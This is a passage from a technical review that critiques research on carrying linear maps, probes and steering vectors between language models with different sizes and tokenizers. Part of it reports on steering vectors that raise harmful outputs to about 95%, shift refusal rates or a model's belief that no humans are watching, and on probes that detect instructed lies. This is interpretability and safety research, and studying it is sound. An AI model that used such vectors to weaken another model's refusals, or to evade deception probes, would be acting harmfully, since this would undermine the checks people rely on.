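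A linear classifier with four classes depends on only three directions, so high accuracy confirms the map in only a very small part of the space. Gorbett and Jana also used the classifier's confidence, which depends on more than the predicted class, to detect texts from a different dataset. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72 in one case and fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in another, so the map did not preserve the target's confidence well.

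They then fitted the map on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews. The table gives the range of accuracies over three pairs of models:

| Dataset | Target's own vectors | Map from unrelated text | Same, plus 128 task texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92–93% | 71–86% | 88–89% |
| DBpedia | 99% | 54–80% | 94–97% |
| TREC | 95–97% | 58–66% | 81–87% |
| MNLI | 62–78% | 45–64% | 49–73% |

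When the map was fitted on unrelated text, accuracy on DBpedia fell by up to 46 points, and adding 128 texts from the task recovered most of that. If an exact affine relation existed between the two spaces, any sufficiently varied text would recover it, so the table supports a weaker claim than Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that the relation is largely independent of the task. A fitted map evidently works best on texts like those used to fit it, so anyone moving a probe should include text from the probe's own domain.

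### Answering questions through another model's head

In the generation experiments, the source model runs all of its layers on the text so far. An affine map carries its final state into the target's space, and the target's output head chooses the highest-scoring token. None of the target's layers takes part. Gorbett and Jana fitted each map on 4,000 prompts and tested five pairs of models, in both directions, on 100 questions from the MMLU exam:

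| Source → output head | Source alone | Target alone | Source through target's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.2-1B | 70% | 42% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma-3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B → Gemma-3-270M | 58% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3-8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |
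| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

They describe an asymmetry in which mapping from a stronger to a weaker model preserves accuracy, while mapping from a weaker to a stronger one lowers it. This is true when the results are compared with the target's own accuracy. But the source does all the computation, and a better head cannot supply knowledge that the source lacks. Compared with the source's own accuracy, the losses range from 0 to 14 points and tend to be larger for weaker sources. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of these differences are uncertain. Gemma-3-270M scored 20% and 21% as a source, but its own accuracy of 22% is no better than guessing among four options.

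The answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, and nearly every vocabulary has a token for each letter. This may be why even Gemma's head could read Qwen's states, although the two tokenizers split text very differently.

### How much the tokenizer explains

Writing whole sentences was harder. Two language models graded answers to 100 instructions on a scale from 1 to 10. Eleven mapped pairs of larger models scored between 3.9 and 4.7, while the large models on their own mostly scored between 6.5 and 7.1. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.0 on its own. Human ratings on a five-point scale showed a similar gap, averaging 3.0 for good mapped pairs and 4.5 for good single models.

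All source models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed, even with a shared tokenizer. For example, Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.8 through the head of Llama-3-8B. The weakness of the source models doesn't fully explain these failures, since Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.0 on its own but 1.2 through Llama's head.

Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the strongest predictor of quality was the exact token match rate, which is the share of positions at which both tokenizers produce the same token for the same text. Its correlation with the grades was 0.898, compared with 0.822 for Jaccard similarity between the vocabularies. Token matching plausibly matters because a final state mainly encodes the source model's prediction of the next token. If the target model has no token for "utilize", the map has to turn a prediction of "utilize" into one of "util".

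However, the correlation is less informative than it looks. Gorbett and Jana list 18 of the larger pairs individually, of which eleven work and seven don't. Within the eleven, the correlation between match rate and grade is only about 0.38. They state that successful pairs have match rates of at least 0.67 and failures at most 0.24, but their list contains exceptions. The clearest is Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B, which have a match rate of 0.672. The grade is 4.13 from Nemo to Qwen but 1.86 from Qwen to Nemo. A match rate is the same in both directions, so something else must have caused the failure from Qwen to Nemo.

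The other six failures all involve the head of a Gemma 3 model or of Mistral-7B. These models' tokenizers match those of the source models poorly, but their heads may also be hard to use for other reasons. A pair of two large Gemma models would separate the two explanations, but the list doesn't contain one. Tokenizer mismatch is therefore a likely but unconfirmed cause of the poor text.

### The layer sweep

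The experiment with the most direct bearing on depth used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between layers at similar relative depths, again on 4,000 MMLU questions, and measured accuracy on 100 others:

| Position of the mapped layers | Qwen → Llama | Llama → Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of the depth | 0% | 0% |
| About half | 0% | 0% |
| About three quarters | 0% | 0% |
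| One layer before the end | 67% | 0% |
| Last layer | 70% | 58% |

The paper concludes that a simple linear map between the models exists only at the top of the residual stream. The procedure does not support this, because every mapped state was decoded with the target's output head, and the paper describes no run through the target's remaining layers. At half depth, the map imitates a state from Llama's layer 16, but the head normally receives a state that has passed through sixteen more layers.

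If the map at half depth were perfect, the head would receive exactly Llama's own layer-16 state, and the score would depend only on whether Llama's head can read Llama's own middle layers. If it can't, the score is 0% however good the map is. The obvious control is to give each head its own model's middle-layer states, but Gorbett and Jana don't report it.

A small experiment on GPT-2 suggests how such a control might turn out. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) applied the model's own output head to its intermediate layers and recovered the correct answer in only 5% to 15% of cases. The evidence is weak because Nyoma had fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to these prompts.

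Gorbett and Jana argue that the maps were not the problem, since the ridge residual was about 10⁻¹² at every depth. As explained earlier, this number probably measures how exactly the software solved the equations rather than how well the maps fit. The way tokens are paired also makes an exact fit implausible. In the " formula" example, both "for" and "m" are paired with "form", so an exact fit would require the map to send two different activations to the same point.

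The paper's training curves are inconsistent with a perfect fit. For a map from OLMo-3-7B to Llama-3-8B, the test loss levels off at about 0.86, and the training loss rises to 1.54 as the number of examples grows to 6,000. Even if the residual did mean a perfect fit, the sweep would only show that the output heads cannot read their own models' middle layers.

In the last two rows, which use states from one layer before the end, mapping from Qwen to Llama still works but the reverse does not. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a map into a wider space (from 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions) is more forgiving than one into a narrower space. Another possible explanation is that Llama's last layer changes its state less than Qwen's does, so Llama's head still works without that layer. Testing each head on its own model's second-to-last state would help decide between these explanations.

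### Running the rest of the target

Chen and colleagues used the test that was missing from the sweep. They stitched a small model and a large one together at middle layers in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families.

The layers, which they matched by SVCCA score, lie between one third and four fifths of the way through the models. They then trained two affine maps together, T↑ from the small model A to the large model B and T↓ in the opposite direction, to minimise

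MSE(T↑(h_A), h_B) + MSE(T↓(h_B), h_A) + α MSE(T↓(T↑(h_A)), h_A) + α MSE(T↑(T↓(h_B)), h_B),

where MSE is the mean squared error and α = 1. The first two terms measure how well each map hits its target. The other two penalise the maps if a round trip doesn't return to its starting point. The training data came from 180,000 web texts, and the loss never involves the next token, so the maps had no opportunity to learn the prediction task directly.

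The table shows the next-token loss on other web texts, with the increase over the model whose later layers ran:

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

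Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. All six combinations have far lower losses, so the later layers can use the mapped activations. The best combination, GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium, predicts text almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone.

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals and limited by the weaker of the two. This fits the best GPT-2 case, but the other five combinations do worse than either model alone. Gemma 2 2B followed by the 9B model has a loss 0.92 higher than the 9B model alone, or 2.5 times the perplexity. A linear map between middle layers is therefore useful, but it loses a good deal of information.

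They also report that a round trip from the small model to the large one and back raises the loss by less than 1%. This is not strong evidence of a shared representation, because the training rewards maps that undo each other. Even a random map into a wider space can be undone if it keeps all the dimensions.

### Probes within a family

A map between models has to preserve less for a probe than for a stitched model, since a probe reads only one direction or a few. Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer on eight classification datasets by mapping Pythia-160M's activations into Pythia-70M's space and applying probes trained on Pythia-70M's activations. This is equivalent to transforming the probe's direction by the rule for probes given earlier.

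Some of the probes were dense probes, which use the whole activation. Without retraining, the Pythia-70M dense probe was about as accurate on mapped activations as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. The other probes were sparse probes built on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The strength of each direction is called a feature. A sparse probe uses only the k features whose average value differs most between the two classes, with k between 1 and 50.

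On average, the unchanged sparse probes did better than probes on random features, but they worked poorly on datasets about programming languages and natural languages. Probes retrained on the same mapped features did nearly as well as probes on features learned on Pythia-160M itself. The map had therefore preserved the information, but the original weights and threshold no longer suited the mapped features. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

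Probes can succeed even when much of the activation is lost. The autoencoder left 17% of the variance unexplained in Pythia-70M and 52% when transferred to Pythia-160M. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because activations that pass through the smaller model's space can keep at most as many dimensions as that model has. A probe is unaffected if the transfer preserves the direction it uses.

How well a direction transfers between models depends on what it represents. Chen and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. One structural feature, for example, responds to the last comma in a list. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well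 or badly. A probe for a specific topic is therefore riskier to transfer than one for sentence structure.

Models that descend from a common ancestor may need no map between them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to versions of those models trained further, either on another model's outputs or to follow instructions. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the AUROC changed by less than 0.03 in all eight cases. This agrees with Zhang and Goldstein's finding that descendants keep their ancestor's axes.

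Reusing coordinates without a map fails between unrelated models. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, scored each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions) by how well a probe on its output distinguished truthful from hallucinated answers. The scores for Vicuna-7B correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with those of two models derived from it, but at only 0.04 to 0.08 with those of Mistral-7B. The comparison pairs heads by number, and there is no reason to expect head 5 to do the same job in unrelated models, so the low correlation doesn't rule out transfer with a fitted map.

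### Probes between families

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used fitted linear maps to transfer truthfulness and sentiment probes among a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model. It compared directions ranging from the difference between the two classes' mean activations to a fully trained probe. After transfer, trained probes kept about 80% to 100% of the target model's own probe's AUROC above chance (0.5). For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95, a probe that keeps 80% has an AUROC of 0.86.

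Directions at the mean-difference end failed whenever Gemma was the source or the target. The tokenizer alone cannot explain this, since trained probes transferred successfully between the same models. Unlike a difference of means, a trained probe can give little weight to coordinates with a lot of irrelevant variation. Errors in the map along those coordinates might therefore harm a difference of means more, but this has not been tested.

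Another way to transfer a probe is to keep it fixed and map the other model's activations to it. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does this for probes that detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions. With the best alignment method for each pair, the AUC was 0.77 from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, which share a tokenizer, and 0.73 from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B, which don't. For the second pair, the AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 depending on the method, so the choice of method made a larger difference than the change of family and tokenizer.

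Nyoma transferred probes between models without fitting a map. He ran the same 48 neutral prompts through Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B and took activations at 65% of each model's depth. He described every other activation by its cosine similarity to each of that model's 48 prompt activations, which gives a list of 48 numbers that can be compared across models of any width. A probe trained on one model to distinguish instructed lies from honest answers reached an average AUC of 0.933 on the other two.

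The result is partly an artefact of prompt length, because the prompts that asked for a lie were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. He attributes this to Phi-3 being unusually sensitive to the padding. The experiment used only 24 facts and prompts that tell the model to lie, so it provides little evidence about deception in general. But the Qwen and SmolLM2 result is further evidence that models with different tokenizers can share a direction below the last layers.

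For some purposes, a model's text can be used in place of its activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) runs one model's output through a second model that already has a hallucination probe. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well whether its training texts came from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B, with AUCs within 0.02 of each other. This method requires no map between the two models' activations, but the only information it uses from the first model is its text.

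### Injection into a model with a different tokenizer

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, transferred middle-layer activations between models with different tokenizers and ran them through the target model's remaining layers. He used a small neural network instead of a linear map to predict the target's representation of a question at half depth from the source's. For three pairs among Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the prediction was closer to the target's representation of the correct question than to those of the 19 others in 45% to 50% of cases, where chance is 5%.

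He then gave the target the bare prompt "Answer:", replaced its middle-layer activation at the last position with the predicted vector, and let it write up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the text's representation was closest to that of the source's question. As a control, he injected the vector for a different question:

| Source → target | Correct question injected | Other question injected |
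|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

The one positive result is barely significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.047). It is based on 7 successes in 30 trials (ten questions with three random seeds each). The test treats all 30 trials as independent, but the successes could come from as few as three questions. The successful texts were usually related to the question but did not answer it. For "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

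The two failures may have causes other than incompatibility between the middle layers of models with different tokenizers. Cárdenas Piepereit lists possible causes that include the compression of Mistral's weights to 4 bits and a poor choice of layer. The method also puts a single vector that represents a whole question at one position, whereas a stitched model receives a mapped activation for every token. The target model therefore received far less information than in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

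### What comes from the test and what from the tokenizer

The layer sweep most likely produced zeros because the test sent middle-layer states straight to the output head. Chen and colleagues successfully stitched models together at middle layers, which shows that linear maps between those layers can work. The transferred probes suggest that at least some directions below the last layers also correspond between models with different tokenizers.

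Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of models that share a tokenizer and come from one family, so their results don't show that the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B could be stitched. They name a test across families as future work. Different tokenizers also make stitching harder, because the target's later layers attend to earlier positions and so need one mapped activation for every target token. If the source splits " formula" into three tokens and the target into two, the mapping must drop one source activation or merge two. Probes avoid this problem because they can be applied at positions where both tokenizers have reached the same character.

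The missing experiment would map activations from layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B to layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, run Llama's remaining sixteen layers, and measure next-token loss only at points in the text where both models' tokens end. Repeating it with two models of similar size that share a tokenizer but weren't derived from a common model would show how much of the loss is due to the difference in tokenizers. Until both experiments are run, the evidence for a tokenizer effect is strongest at the output head, where the map has to translate the next token from one vocabulary to another.

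## Whether steering directions survive the transfer

A transferred probe only has to find information in a model's activations, but a transferred steering vector also has to change the model's output. The later layers must therefore respond to it as they would to a vector computed in their own model. Researchers have tried transferring steering vectors with maps fitted on stored token vectors and with maps fitted on activations from shared texts. They mostly report success, but some of their strongest results would look the same even if the two models had nothing in common.

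Most of these experiments use contrastive activation addition, a method from Rimsky and colleagues (2024). The experimenter collects texts that show a behaviour and matching texts that don't, records the activation at the last token of each, and subtracts one mean from the other:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋).

The usual test consists of questions with two answers. In one, the model chooses between a million dollars today and a billion dollars in a year, and choosing the million counts as myopic. The experimenter adds the steering vector v at different strengths and measures how the probability of the myopic answer changes. The natural benchmark for a transferred vector is the vector computed from the same texts in the target model.

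### Steering through the output embeddings

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, steered a model by changing its unembedding matrix instead of its activations. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces each token's vector u(y) with

u(y) + εWu(y),

where W is a square matrix learned from texts with and without the unwanted style, and ε sets the strength. For a final hidden state h, this adds ε h·Wu(y) to the token's score. Adding εWᵀh to the hidden state would have the same effect, so LM-Steer amounts to a last-layer steering vector that changes with the context. A fixed vector v at the last layer can only change each token's score by v·u(y), whatever the text, which makes it a weighted list of favoured and disfavoured words.

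To use W in another model, Han and colleagues fit a matrix H that maps the second model's token vectors to the first model's, using the top 4,000 words that both vocabularies contain as anchors. They then apply H to both the hidden state and the token vector, so the steering matrix for the second model is HᵀWH. This is exact only if H is a rotation. Under a general linear relation, hidden states transform by the inverse transpose of H, and the correct matrix would be H⁻¹WH. If H rotates vectors and also scales them by c, HᵀWH is too strong by a factor of c².

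Han and colleagues learned the matrix W on GPT-2 large to reduce toxic language, then moved it to other models ranging in size from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to GPT-J (6 billion), and toxicity fell in all of them. Their main score is the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. On GPT-2 small, the transferred matrix lowered this score from 0.527 to 0.307, while a matrix learned on that model lowered it to 0.296. On GPT-2 medium, the score was 0.308 with the transferred matrix and 0.215 with the model's own.

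Han and colleagues also had to cut the steering strength to a tenth of its usual value to keep the generated text stable, which they attribute to the imprecise map. A difference in length between the two models' token vectors could also have contributed, because of the factor c². GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so these results don't show whether the method works across tokenizers. Han and colleagues describe the method as limited to properties of wording and don't expect it to control sentence structure or lines of argument.

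### Output vectors as a map for middle layers

Lee and colleagues use the same kind of map for steering vectors in middle layers. Their method, EMB2EMB, has three steps:

1. Sample 100,000 tokens from the shared vocabulary and look up their unembedding vectors in both models.
2. Use least squares to fit a matrix E that carries the source model's vectors to the target's.
3. Take a steering vector v from a layer of the source and add αEv to the residual stream at a layer of the target.

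They transferred vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, and from the 1B and 8B versions to the 3B version. The vectors covered seven behaviours, including myopia, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and inventing facts. In most cases, the probability of the behaviour changed with α in much the same way as it did with the target model's own vector.

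In the GPT-2 family, a toxicity vector was subtracted while the models continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. Vectors from another size of GPT-2 usually reduced toxicity about as much as a model's own vectors.

Lee and colleagues point to the residual connections to explain why a map fitted on output vectors should work in a middle layer. Adding u(y) to the last hidden state raises the score of token y. Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, a vector added in a middle layer is still part of the sum at the end, where it raises the scores of tokens whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction.

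The tokens nearest to the steering vectors fit this explanation. At layer 14 of the 3B model, the myopia vector is close to "straightforward" and "simple", and the vector transferred from the 8B model is close to "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". At layer 26, the opposite of the 3B model's own myopia vector is close to "wait" and "delay", and the opposite of the transferred vector is close to "Wait" and "waiting".

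The argument works best for behaviours that depend on particular words, such as toxicity. It does not explain the multiple-choice results. The answers there are the letters (a) and (b), and Lee and colleagues shuffled which letter stood for the myopic option. A vector that only promotes certain tokens might make one letter more likely, but it would not make the myopic answer more likely on average. The later layers must therefore have used the transferred vector to compare the options.

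Steering may have transferred between the Llama 3 models because the models are related. Meta pruned the 1B and 3B models from Llama-3.1-8B, and pruned models tend to keep the original model's axes. A single matrix could therefore relate the models' residual streams at every depth, and their unembedding vectors would be enough to find it. The GPT-2 models were trained separately, but Lee and colleagues tested them only on toxicity, so it remains unclear whether a map fitted on unembedding vectors can transfer a more abstract behaviour between independently trained models.

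As explained earlier, a map fitted on unembedding vectors estimates P⁻ᵀ, but steering vectors transform by P, so EMB2EMB applies the wrong map to them unless P is close to a rotation. Suppose again that P = diag(2, 1), so E = diag(0.5, 1), and let v = (1, 1). In the source model, two tokens have unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and v raises each of their scores by 1. In the target model, the same tokens have unembedding vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The correct steering vector, Pv = (2, 1), again raises both scores by 1. EMB2EMB uses Ev = (0.5, 1) instead, which raises the first score by only 0.25.

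Fitting the map in the opposite direction and transposing it would avoid the problem. If R carries the target's unembedding vectors to the source's, then

(Rᵀv)·u_B(y) = v·Ru_B(y) ≈ v·u_A(y),

so adding Rᵀv in the target changes each token's score by about as much as v does in the source. Lee and colleagues don't compare the two versions. The success of EMB2EMB suggests either that these pairs of models differ by little more than a rotation or that the behaviours tolerate some error in the direction.

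### What happens to the offset

Maps fitted on activations usually include an offset b, but the steering vector v transfers as Pv, without b, because the offset cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. For example, suppose P = diag(2, 1), b = (0, 3), and the two mean activations in model A are (2, 1) and (1, 0), so v = (1, 1). In model B, the means become (4, 4) and (2, 3), and their difference is (2, 1), which equals Pv. Adding the offset to Pv would give (2, 4), which is 37 degrees away from the correct direction. It would also turn a steering vector of zero into (0, 3), which would change the model's activations when it should leave them alone.

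Chen and colleagues leave out the offset when they transfer a steering vector. They derive this from their transfer of sparse autoencoders, where the offset changes only the bias terms and the matrix alone maps the feature directions. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, define the transferred vector as the mapped vector plus the offset. They don't report the offset's size. A small offset would do little harm, but a large one would make the transferred vectors for all behaviours point in nearly the same direction.

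One can also fit a map without an offset, but the matrix then has to map the source model's mean activation to the target model's. Any part of v that lies along the source mean picks up some of the target mean, which has nothing to do with the behaviour. Centring the activations before fitting avoids this.

### Steering across tokenizers

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors in both directions between each pair of the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which all have different tokenizers. The method uses only the activation at the last token of each text, so it doesn't need to pair tokens across models.

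They used the same seven behaviours as Lee and colleagues, with vectors from layer 13 of 32 in the two Llama models and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2. For four other concepts (happiness, fear, harmful output and gender bias), they steered at several layers at once and used the main direction of variation among the differences between paired texts as the vector, instead of the mean difference.

Huang and colleagues fitted each map by least squares, without an offset. In the main experiment, they used the texts that define the concept itself, between 128 and 1,000 examples. In another, they used the texts of a different concept. The table shows averages calculated from their results over the three targets and six pairs:

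| Measure | No steering | Target's own vector | Map from the same concept | Map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven behaviours, multiple choice (%) | 56.9 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 66.9 |
| Seven behaviours, free text (0–10) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Happiness in free text (0–10) | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear in free text (0–10) | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Harmful outputs (%) | 1 | 95 | 94 | 51 |
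| Gendered words in patient descriptions (%, steering lowers it) | 78 | 47 | 51 | 42 |

The multiple-choice row gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, graded the free text.

With a map from the same concept, the transferred vectors match the target's own almost exactly. But this match is largely built into the procedure. Let the rows of X be the source's activations on the concept's texts and the rows of Y the target's. Even if each example is a pair, there are at most 2,000 texts, while the activations have at least 3,584 numbers. As long as the rows of X are linearly independent, least squares therefore finds a matrix T with XT = Y exactly. The steering vector is a weighted sum of rows, v_A = aᵀX, with positive weights for texts that show the behaviour and negative weights for the others. Mapping it gives

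v_A T = aᵀXT = aᵀY = v_B,

which is the target's own vector. The result would be the same if X contained random numbers. Nor does the procedure save any work, because the target has already processed every text needed to compute v_B directly.

For the four additional concepts, the source vector is also a weighted sum of differences between the source model's activations. The map turns it into a sum of the target model's activation differences with the same weights, so the transferred vector is again made of the target's activations.

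This also affects what Huang and colleagues call weak-to-strong transfer. The vector for harmful output made at most 54% of outputs harmful in Qwen2-0.5B, but its mapped version made 86% to 88% harmful in Qwen2-7B. They fitted the map on the 128 examples that define the concept, which is fewer than the small model's 896 dimensions even if each example is a pair and counts twice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a small model's representation is good enough to steer a large one.

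Maps fitted on another concept, which are a real test of transfer, kept about 86% of the effect of the target's own vector in multiple choice (10.0 of 11.6 points). In free text, they kept roughly half of a much smaller effect. Transfer was less reliable for emotions. The average gain was 1.3 points for happiness and 0.4 for fear, compared with 3.1 and 3.0 with the target's own vector. Harmful outputs rose to 51%, compared with 95% with that vector. Gender bias was the only measure that changed at least as much as it did with the target's own vector.

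Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases for these maps, but their table contains 108 comparisons, and in 22 of them the result was worse than with no steering. Sixteen of the 22 are free-text scores for the seven behaviours, where even the target model's own vector had little effect.

The small number of texts probably explains part of the loss. The pseudoinverse sets to zero any part of a steering vector that lies outside the span of the fitted texts. Huang and colleagues seem to have paired concepts within each of the two groups. The four further concepts have 128 to 204 examples each, so a map fitted on one of them covers at most about 400 of the thousands of dimensions. The seven behaviours have 290 to 1,000 examples each and share a question format, so the texts for one behaviour probably cover more of another's steering vector.

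The results for the four further concepts are also hard to compare because Huang and colleagues set the steering strength by hand for each pair. For fear in Qwen2-7B, they used 4 with the model's own vector and 6 with the vectors from same-concept maps, which may be why the transferred vectors scored higher. With maps from another concept, they used only 0.5 for fear in Qwen2 and Llama 2, the two targets where the transferred vectors had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1, they used 5.5 for the vector from Llama 2, and the fear score rose by 2.2 points. A wrong direction or a low strength could explain the failures.

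As a control, they replaced the map with a random matrix, and the multiple-choice probabilities moved towards 50%, which is chance level. But the matrix's entries were probably too large for a fair comparison. The distances that Huang and colleagues report between fitted and random matrices imply random entries with a standard deviation of about 1. Such a matrix makes a vector roughly 60 times longer, which could disrupt a model's answers whatever the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length as the transferred one would be a better control.

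Despite these problems, the multiple-choice results with maps from another concept are evidence that a linear map can carry steering vectors between the middle layers of models with different tokenizers. They go beyond probe results because the target's later layers had to act on the transferred direction. However, they cover only one question format, and the same pairs of models did much worse on emotions.

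### Maps fitted on general text

Bello and colleagues avoid this circularity by fitting the map on text unrelated to the behaviour, 10 million tokens from the Pile. They hypothesise that an affine map exists between models that share a tokenizer and training data, and test this on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using layer 20 of each. They write that the two layers should have similar relative depth, but layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers and 48% of the way through the larger model's 42.

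"Aligning Input Embeddings and Intermediate Activations Across Language Models" evaluates the transferred vectors on 13 multiple-choice tasks. For each question, it measures how far the 9B model's score for one answer exceeds its score for the other, once with the model's own steering vector and once with the vector transferred from the 2B model. The average correlation between the two sets of results ranges from 0.73 for myopia to 0.98 for the belief that no humans are watching.

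These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. At a strength of zero, the two sets are identical and correlate perfectly. At other strengths, the model is still more likely to give some answers than others for reasons unrelated to steering. If the 9B model's own vector shifted all questions by a similar amount, a transferred vector with no effect would also produce a high correlation. Bello and colleagues don't report the baseline needed to check this, which is the correlation between the 9B model's results with its own vector and its results without steering. They also report small squared differences between the two sets, from 0.005 to 0.096, again without comparing them to unsteered results.

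In their refusal experiment, a vector from the instruction-tuned 2B model changed the 9B model's refusal rate about as much as the 9B model's own vector did. Each point on the curves averages only 15 responses, so the experiment could miss a moderate difference between the two.

Bello and colleagues also transferred three sparse autoencoder features from the 2B model, for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. They fitted a map from the strengths of all the 2B model's features to the 9B model's activations, rather than mapping the features' directions. This map steered the 9B model better than the map between activations did. They expected this because an activation may not preserve the feature strengths perfectly. In effect, the small model's feature strengths serve as labels for the text, such as whether it mentions dogs, and the regression estimates how the large model's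 activations change with those labels.

Bello and colleagues offer one more argument for a linear relation, based on the autoencoders' dictionaries. They tried to predict the 2B model's 16,384 dictionary vectors, of 2,304 numbers each, from the 9B model's, of 3,584 numbers each. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, which they call small because random matrices gave a much larger one. The comparison depends on scale. If the dictionary vectors have length 1, as they do in the Gemma Scope autoencoders used here, the whole 2B dictionary has a norm of √16,384 = 128. For unrelated vectors of length 1, the expected error is

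128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113.

The result is therefore about what chance would produce. This is expected, because the calculation pairs vectors by their position in the two dictionaries, and nothing makes separately trained autoencoders list their features in the same order. It isn't evidence for or against the steering results.

### Languages that transfer and languages that don't

Chen and colleagues used the same two Gemma models but mapped layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 33 of the 9B model, which are 77% and 79% of the way through the models. They transferred vectors that switch the language of a reply. They computed a vector for each language from 100 paired passages of EuroParl, a collection of translated debates from the European Parliament, and scaled it to length 1. To steer, they set the activation's component along the vector to a fixed value instead of adding a multiple of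 the vector.

For each language, the share of replies in that language was measured with the transferred vector and with the 9B model's own vector. The differences between these shares cluster near 0 and near 1, so transferred vectors work about as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. An average over languages would hide this pattern.

Several explanations are possible. The first is that the outcome is nearly all-or-nothing, since a reply is usually either in French or not. If steering must reach a certain strength before the model switches to a language, a gradual loss of accuracy in the map would appear as success for some languages and failure for others. The second is that Chen and colleagues trained their maps on mostly English web text, which may hardly vary along the directions that distinguish some of the other languages. The third is that the 2B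 model may represent some languages too poorly to provide a useful vector. Steering at higher strengths would test the first explanation, and refitting the map on multilingual text would test the second.

The successes are still informative because the full activations transferred badly between these two layers, raising next-token loss by 39% in the stitching experiment. A steering vector can survive such a map if its direction is one the map preserves.

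*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in models that call external tools, uses a more cautious procedure for transfer from a smaller model to a larger sibling:

1. Run both models on the same benign inputs.
2. Centre each model's activations and project them onto their first k principal components, the directions along which they vary most.
3. Fit a ridge regression from the source's components to the target's.
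4. Use the target's components to convert the prediction back into an activation.

The complete map is V_B M V_Aᵀ, where the columns of V_A and V_B are the two sets of components and M is the regression matrix. Because the map is fitted on benign inputs, it cannot reproduce the target's own steering vector the way a map fitted on the contrast texts does. Dropping the smaller components also reduces noise, but it removes any part of a steering vector outside the source's first k components. Benign inputs may vary little along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so a small k could remove the direction the experimenter wants to transfer.

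### Comparing the two kinds of map

| | Fitted on output vectors | Fitted on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4,000 to 100,000 shared tokens, no text | From 128 examples to 10 million tokens of text, run through both models |
| Layers | One map for all layers | One map for each pair of layers |
| Steering tested across tokenizers | No | Yes, by Huang and colleagues |
| Concepts tested | Toxicity, and seven behaviours between related models | The same seven behaviours, emotions, harmful output, refusal, language of the reply |

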